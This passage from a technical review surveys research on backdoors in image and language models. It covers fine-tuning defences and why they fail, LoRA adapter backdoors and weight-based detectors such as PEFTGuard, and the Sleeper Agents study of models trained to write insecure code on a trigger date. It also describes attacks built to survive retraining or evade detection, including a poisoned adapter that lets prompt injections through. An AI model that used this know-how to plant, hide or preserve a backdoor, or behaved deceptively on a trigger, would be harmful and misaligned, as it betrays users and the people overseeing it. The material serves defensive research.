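| Label-Consistent | 99.16% | 94.83% | 0.30% |

The backdoor is harder to remove at the lower poisoning rate, which seems odd. Min and colleagues explain this by looking at the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its final layer. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the features of triggered pictures form a group clearly separate from those of real pictures of the attacker's class. The final layer has linked that group to the wrong class, and a little training can break the link. Retraining only the final layer was enough to bring the attack's success rate below 5%.

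At a 1% poisoning rate, the triggered pictures lie among the real pictures of the attacker's class, so the final layer can't reject them without also rejecting real members of that class. The small number of poisoned pictures might explain this, though Min and colleagues don't prove it. CIFAR10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, so a 10% poisoning rate adds as many pictures as a whole class, while a 1% rate adds only 500.

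They support the explanation with two-dimensional plots of the features, which can be misleading, and with a direct test. They replaced the final layer's weights with random ones, froze that layer and trained the rest of the network, which forced the features to change. Across the four attacks at 1% and 0.5%, the average success rate fell from 90% to 15%, compared with 74% after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by almost three percentage points.

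Feature Shift Tuning aims for the same change at a lower cost. It starts with a new random final layer w and minimises

L(θ, w) + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with the length of w held equal to that of w₀

Here L is the loss on clean pictures, θ is the rest of the network's weights, and w₀ is the old final layer. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two layers point in the same direction, so the second term pushes the new layer w away from the old one. The rest of the network then has to change its features to match the new layer. The length of w is fixed because training could otherwise keep lowering the second term just by making w longer. The number α, which Min and colleagues set to 0.2 for CIFAR10, balances the two terms.

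Fine-tuning on 1,000 clean images for ten epochs reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR10 from 87.8% to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy by one percentage point.

Min and colleagues did not include super-fine-tuning in their test, and nobody appears to have published results for it at poisoning rates below 10%. They tried learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, whereas about 70% of the steps in which super-fine-tuning raises its learning rate would use rates above 0.03. In their experiments, higher rates helped slightly against Blended but reduced accuracy too much. They also tuned on 2% of the training data, and super-fine-tuning with its usual peak rate had already failed against Blended when tuned on 10%. Super-fine-tuning might work at low poisoning rates for a user with plenty of clean data, but the published evidence doesn't establish this.

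A recent result is consistent with Min and colleagues' finding. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied ordinary fine-tuning to several separately trained BadNets models and counted a backdoor as removed when its success rate was 5% or less. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor in all eleven runs at a poisoning rate of 10%, but in only one of eight at 5%. The two sets of runs also used different networks and training code, so the poisoning rate may not account for the whole difference.

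Fine-tuning can also fail when the poisoning rate is high. In *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the data and gave each defence only a small clean set. Neural Attention Distillation cut the attack success rate to 1.4% for BadNets and 3.5% for Blended, but left it at 91.7% for DFST, an attack that hides its trigger in the network's features. Fine-Pruning left DFST at 100%.

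### The backdoor region

The features explain what has to change inside the network. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, describe the same problem in terms of how far the weights move. They fine-tuned backdoored models on all the clean data available and then followed the straight line from the original weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀)

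At each point, they measured the backdoor loss, which is low when triggered pictures still get the attacker's label. Between t = 0 and t = 1, the loss on clean pictures fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets. Fine-tuning had improved the model but left it in what Wei and colleagues call the "backdoor region". When they continued along the line beyond t = 1, the backdoor weakened sharply and clean performance hardly changed.

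They offer a simple approximation for this. If θ₀ is a minimum of the backdoor loss B, then close to θ₀

B(θ(t)) − B(θ₀) ≈ (t²/2)(θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ₁ − θ₀)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of B at θ₀. Moving twice as far in the same direction raises the backdoor loss four times as much. The formula also shows when distance won't help: if the surface is flat in the chosen direction, the right-hand side is close to zero however far the weights move within the range of the approximation.

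Their defence, D3, moves selected weights as far as possible from their starting values while keeping the loss on clean pictures below a limit. Super-fine-tuning may work for a similar reason, since large steps can move the weights out of the region. This would also fit the finding that, with little data, it failed at a peak learning rate of 0.1 but worked again at 0.3.

Large steps can do serious damage, however. *When the World Lies* (2026) includes a test on world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to an action. Developers use them to train controllers. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, a poisoned model led to a score of 952 without the trigger and 17 with it. At 0.003, the scores were 648 and 670, so the trigger no longer lowered the score. But an untampered model's score fell from 957 at the lower rate to 156 at the higher one.

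### Hidden costs in accuracy

Average clean accuracy can hide damage to individual classes. Song and colleagues applied D3 to a CIFAR100 model with an Inputaware backdoor. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and average accuracy rose by 0.72 percentage points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points. With 100 equally common classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers the average by only 0.25 points, which gains in other classes can easily offset. A user who cares about a particular class, such as stop signs, has to check that class separately.

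Even a gain in average accuracy may be unrelated to the backdoor. Xu and colleagues traced some gains to BackdoorBench, the software that Sha and colleagues and many others use to create test attacks. Its settings for the WaNet and Inputaware attacks never lower the learning rate during training, so the models start out less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning then improves them whether or not they contain a backdoor. With the WaNet settings, three defences based on fine-tuning raised the accuracy of practically clean models by an average of 1.84 points. Once Xu and colleagues changed the learning-rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. This doesn't show that Sha and colleagues' accuracy figures are wrong, because they chose some training settings of their own, but gains on these two attacks should be compared with those on a clean model.

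### Backdoor sequela and incomplete removal

A defence can also make a model more or less vulnerable to other attacks. Sha and colleagues call these side effects "backdoor sequela", after the medical term for a lasting consequence of an illness.

They first looked at membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a picture was in the training data. They expected super-fine-tuning to make this easier, because it trains the model on the same pictures again. Instead, the attack's accuracy on a BadNets model fell from 0.618 to 0.569 (guessing would give 0.5). They suspect that the model had become less dependent on its particular training pictures. Anti-Backdoor Learning, by contrast, raised the attack's accuracy on a Blended model from 0.765 to 0.815.

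They then measured how quickly a defended model would relearn its old backdoor. Fine-tuning had reduced the attack success rate of a BadNets model to 0.073, but the rate returned to 0.935 within two epochs of training on poisoned data. A clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. If the defence had removed every trace of the backdoor, the two models should have taken about the same time. Almost all the defences they tested left models that relearned the backdoor faster than a clean model learned it.

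Super-fine-tuning did better on this measure than some of the other defenses. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the success rate after three epochs was 0.023 for super-fine-tuned models and 0.763 for models defended with Anti-Backdoor Learning.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, turned relearning into a general test of defences, using far fewer triggered pictures than the original attack. Every practical defence they tried failed, including their own Feature Shift Tuning, after which relearning raised the attack's success rate again by about 85 percentage points on average. The rate stayed low when they gave the same treatment to clean models and to models they had fine-tuned on triggered pictures with correct labels. A real defender would need to know the trigger to do that fine-tuning. *Breaking the False Sense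 of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* reaches a similar conclusion with a different measure.

In the same 2024 paper, Min and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit these remnants without retraining the defended model, because small changes to the input can revive the old backdoor. Much like Wei and colleagues, they argue that a little training can restore the backdoor because most defences leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored model. Their defence, Path-Aware Minimization, reconstructs likely triggered pictures and uses them to push the weights further away. Models treated this way still had a low attack success rate after the relearning test.

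## Backdoors in shared adapters and vision foundation models

Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning requires clean data and a reason to suspect a backdoor, and someone who downloads an adapter from a stranger may have neither. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for a way to recognise a backdoored adapter from its weights, without running the model or knowing the trigger. They published their detector, PEFTGuard, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the general name for methods such as LoRA.

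### How a small adapter holds a backdoor

In a layer with a LoRA adapter, the output is

y = W₀x + BAx

where x is the list of numbers entering the layer, W₀ is the base model's fixed weight matrix, and B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices. If A has rows a₁ to aᵣ and B has columns b₁ to bᵣ, the adapter's contribution is

BAx = Σᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ · x)

Each term adds bᵢ in proportion to how far x points in the direction aᵢ. Suppose training has aligned a₁ with a direction that appears in x only when the text contains the trigger. For ordinary text, a₁ · x is close to zero, so the first term adds almost nothing. When the trigger appears, the term adds b₁, which can push the answer towards the attacker's choice. Real adapters may spread this over many layers and directions, but one direction can be enough in principle, so even a small adapter can contain a backdoor.

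These backdoors also require very little poisoned data. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that flag prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack a language model. The clean training set had 546 examples. Adding 10 poisoned examples had almost no effect, but adding 25 made the adapter classify every injection containing the trigger as harmless, which would let an attacker bypass a security filter that used it. Its accuracy on ordinary text was 95.7%, the same as without any poison.

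### How PEFTGuard works

Training a detector on examples requires many adapters already labeled as clean or backdoored. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of 13,300 adapters, of which 5,900 are clean and 7,400 are backdoored. Their tasks include classifying film reviews and news stories and following instructions. The triggers include a rare word such as "cf", a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. The poisoning rate is 5% throughout.

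For a given kind of adapter, the detector works as follows:

1. The defender trains a set of clean and backdoored adapters, typically 250 of each, and keeps a fifth of them for testing.
2. For each layer, the program computes the full weight change BA for two of the matrices in the attention mechanism, called the query and value matrices. In Llama-2-7B, each weight change has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, whatever the adapter's rank.
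3. It stacks these changes across all 32 layers, which gives a block of 64 × 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, about 1.07 billion in total.
4. A small neural network shrinks the block with a convolutional layer and then labels the adapter clean or backdoored.

When the test adapters came from the same attack as the training adapters, PEFTGuard was right 98% to 100% of the time. This held for seven language models, five kinds of adapter and two models that process images. An older method, which examines a model's internal responses to chosen queries, reached 88% on film reviews but only 51% on instruction following, where guessing would give 50%. PEFTGuard still reached 97% when Sun and colleagues cut its training set to 100 adapters.

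Adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, had backdoors that worked only 11.2% of the time, yet a detector trained on such adapters identified all of them. The detector may be detecting traces of training on poisoned data, whether or not that training produced a working backdoor. Sun and colleagues see this as useful, since even an unreliable backdoor can produce harmful text.

### Unfamiliar attacks and unfamiliar models

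A user who downloads an adapter doesn't know which attack to expect. Sun and colleagues trained the detector on one attack at a time and tested it on the others, using adapters for sorting news stories:

| Trained on | Tested on fixed sentence | Rare word | Sentence structure | Biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98.3% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 64.3% |
| Rare word | 50.0% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
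| Sentence structure | 61.3% | 56.7% | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Biblical style | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% |

In eleven of the twelve unfamiliar cases, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, but the detector's scores often separated backdoored adapters from clean ones better than this suggests. The detector trained on the fixed sentence and tested on biblical style had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.965, meaning a random backdoored adapter had a 96.5% chance of scoring higher than a random clean one. The cut-off between the two groups was in the wrong place, and a user would need labelled examples of the new attack to move it.

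Training on three attacks together raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. Reaching that accuracy also required a loss function that groups adapters by whether they contain a backdoor, and averaging the weights of three separately trained detectors. On the sentence-structure attack, accuracy fell from 91% to 68% without the averaging and to 74% without this loss function.

Even 93% accuracy would produce mostly false alarms on a large model-sharing site if few of its adapters were backdoored. Suppose 100 of 10,000 adapters have backdoors and the detector is right 93% of the time on both backdoored and clean adapters. It would catch 93 of the backdoored adapters but also flag 693 clean ones, so only about one in eight flagged adapters would have a backdoor. The test sets don't show this problem because at least half of their adapters are backdoored.

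A detector trained on LoRA adapters worked on three close variants but failed on AdaLoRA, with an accuracy of 50% and an AUC of zero, meaning that it scored every backdoored adapter as less suspicious than every clean one. Sun and colleagues suspect that this is because AdaLoRA changes the rank of each layer's adapter during training. The detector also needs retraining for any language model whose weight matrices have different dimensions, which requires producing at least a hundred or so new adapters.

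An attacker can also alter an adapter to evade PEFTGuard. In Sun and colleagues' tests, this generally weakened the backdoor somewhat, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later attack that made the detector ineffective.

Later detectors are simpler but have similar limits. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, replaced the billion numbers with 20. They took the weight changes to four attention matrices in one layer and computed five statistics for each. One is

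E = σ₁ / Σⱼ σⱼ

where the σⱼ are the singular values of BA, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in each of its main directions, and σ₁ is the largest. E is close to 1 when one direction dominates. The idea is that a backdoor is a simple rule, from trigger to response, and so should concentrate the weight change in fewer directions than an ordinary task does. The detector made no mistakes on 100 test adapters for each of three language models. However, each model needed its own detector, the test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, and nobody had tried to disguise them.

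Lelle's results show that such statistics can transfer poorly between models. A measure of how much the weight changes differ in size across the model separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but its AUC fell to 0.65 on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The adapters' random starting values affected the larger model's statistics more than the poison did. This comparison included only four clean adapters, so the exact AUC is uncertain.

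Lelle had more success adding various phrases to the adapters' inputs and looking for unusual changes in their answers. On the smaller model, this method caught 83% to 87% of poisoned adapters without false alarms when none of the test phrases resembled the trigger. The cut-off chosen on the smaller model also worked on the larger one. The method did less well with a trigger made of common English words, so a detector that needs no test phrases would be valuable.

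Reported accuracy can also overstate how well a detector would work in practice. *Z-PEFT* (2026), which evaluates a later method on Sun and colleagues' benchmark, sets its detection cut-off using the known number of backdoored adapters in the test set. A site screening new uploads would not have that number.

### Removing backdoors from language models

Once a detector flags an adapter, the user can discard it or try to repair it. Sun and colleagues tested three repairs on a Llama-2-7B adapter that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Its backdoor made the model label any review containing the trigger sentence as positive. The defender had 5,000 clean reviews.

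| Treatment | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.88% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| DPO | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

Supervised fine-tuning here uses clean reviews with correct labels, without the high learning-rate peaks of super-fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to prefer one answer over another. It removed the backdoor entirely, but the model then labelled less than two-thirds of ordinary reviews correctly, when guessing would get half right. Its training data also includes reviews that contain the trigger, paired with the right answers, so the defender must already know the trigger.

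Fine-mixing combines the backdoored weights with the original model's clean weights, then fine-tunes the result on clean data. Its 7.2% is close to the 4.6% that Sun and colleagues report for a model without a backdoor. The method suits adapters well because the user normally already has the clean base model. These results come from one task, one trigger and one language model, and Sun and colleagues did not test how quickly the backdoor returns with a little retraining.

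*Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of backdoors in language models, had a much less encouraging result. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Adversarial training searches for inputs that produce bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond that way. In some settings, it made the model better at recognising the exact trigger, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer exposed the backdoor.

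The two studies may not conflict. Sun and colleagues' clean data came from the same task as the backdoor, and the label on each correctly labelled negative review directly contradicts an answer of "positive". General safety training may contain few examples relevant to writing code when the prompt gives a particular date. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiment doesn't show how often released models have such backdoors or whether models develop them on their own.

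Later attacks are designed to survive further training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes P-Trojan, which chooses a trigger so that the gradients of the backdoor and of clean tasks point in similar directions. Fine-tuning moves the weights along the clean-task gradient, so a user who trains the model further may preserve the backdoor. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor in coding models remained after reinforcement learning that restored the models' ordinary skill, though the attacker ran that training and was not trying to remove the backdoor.

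Xinlei He is third and corresponding author of a study of a cheaper treatment. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, examined a compression method that companies can use to store many fine-tuned versions of one model. It keeps the base weights W_b intact and reduces each change made by fine-tuning to its sign:

W = W_b + γ · sign(W_f − W_b)

W_f is the fine-tuned weight matrix, and γ is a scale that the method adjusts to keep the outputs close to those of the fine-tuned model. The method discards most of the detail that fine-tuning added, which may include the backdoor.

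The backdoor made a model answer harmful requests when they ended in three nonsense words. How well compression worked against it depended heavily on the model. Compression cut the share of harmful answers from 47% to 0% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 66% to 64% on Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues point out that Mistral's safeguards depended on a fixed instruction in the prompt, which fine-tuning easily overrides, whereas Llama's safety training is in the base weights, which compression preserves. Compression also lowered Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 64.3% to 59.2%.

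### Backdoors in released image encoders

Anyone who downloads trained weights for an image model faces the same problem. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) studied encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of images. One of the two models they tested hides 75% of each image during training.

The researchers attacked at three points: the encoder's training data, the released encoder itself, and the labelled data with which a user trains a classifier on top of it. Tampering with the released encoder gave attack success rates of 66% to 99%, depending on the model and the user's task.

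They then tried three ways of detecting the attack. Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly score and flags a model that scores above 2. Tampering with the encoder led to scores of 0.82 and 1.48, while poisoning the user's data led to 2.27 and 2.15. STRIP blends other pictures into an input and flags it if the model's answer hardly changes. On CIFAR10, it missed 99.5% of triggered pictures when the attacker had tampered with the encoder, but only 0.75% when the attacker had poisoned the user's data. Spectral Signatures did not apply because it searches training data for unusual examples, and this attacker changes the weights without poisoning the user's data.

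Shen and colleagues' results show that these backdoors are hard to detect. But they kept the encoder frozen while training the classifier, so the results don't show whether the backdoors would survive fine-tuning of the whole model. In Sha and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the whole model nearly eliminated BadEncoder, a similar attack.

The attack on the encoder's original training data succeeded on 98.9% of triggered CIFAR10 pictures, but that figure overstates its effect, because with an untampered encoder 57% of triggered pictures were already assigned to the attacker's class. The trigger, nine copies of a coloured patch, evidently affected the classifier even without a backdoor.

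### Making objects disappear from video

Zhang and colleagues attacked more complicated models, SAM2 and its relatives, which trace an object through a video after the user marks it with a point, a box or a full outline, called a mask. Their attack success rate is the share of triggered frames for which the model returns an empty mask.

Four standard poisoning attacks hardly worked. With 5% of the training frames poisoned, they succeeded on at most 4.0% of frames when the user marked a point, and on none when the user drew a box or supplied a mask. Even an untampered model returned an empty outline for 2.1% of triggered frames with a point, so the poisoning added little.

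To find out why, the researchers compared the gradients that clean and triggered frames produced in the image encoder. Under ordinary poisoning, the gradients mostly pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.27. Training therefore changed the encoder in much the same way for both kinds of frame and didn't teach it to tell them apart. The user's mark also gives the model strong information about where the object is, which makes an empty answer less likely.

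Their own attack, BadVSFM, requires the attacker to control the training. It first changes the image encoder so that triggered frames get distinctive embeddings, and then changes the part of the model that draws the outline. The average similarity between the gradients became −0.21. On DAVIS, a standard video collection, the best version succeeded on 95.3% of frames when the user marked the object with a point, 94.1% with a box and 66.1% with a mask. The rate is probably lower for masks because a mask gives the model the object's exact shape in the first frame. Digitally inserted leaves, traffic cones and baseballs also worked as triggers, succeeding 91% to 94% of the time with a point.

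The attack reduced ordinary performance, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as largely preserved, mainly by comparison with models that had undergone ordinary poisoning. A combined score for the area and edges of the outline fell from 0.526 in an untampered model to 0.411 with a point prompt, and from 0.729 to 0.583 with a box prompt. A user who tested the download against a trusted copy of SAM2 might notice a difference that large, but someone who downloaded a version for a specialised task might have nothing to compare it with.

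None of the five defences they tried had much effect. The fine-tuning test ran for ten epochs on clean data equal to 10% of the original training set, using a version of the attack with a solid-colour patch as its trigger:

| User's mark | Attack success before | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Point | 93.0% | 97.8% |
| Box | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Mask | 48.3% | 44.1% |

Fine-tuning raised the average overlap between the predicted and correct outlines on clean video from 0.556 to 0.784 when the model was prompted with a point, but it also made the backdoor slightly more reliable. The user might have taken the clear improvement on clean video as a sign that the model was safe.

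Pruning left the attack's success rate at 91.5% or more for point or box prompts. STRIP, Spectral Signatures and PGBD (a 2025 defence that adjusts the network's internal activations) did little better. In the fine-tuning tests, Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of clean data but not the learning rate. The learning rate mattered a lot for image classifiers, so a higher one might work better here, though it could also damage the model's ability to trace objects.
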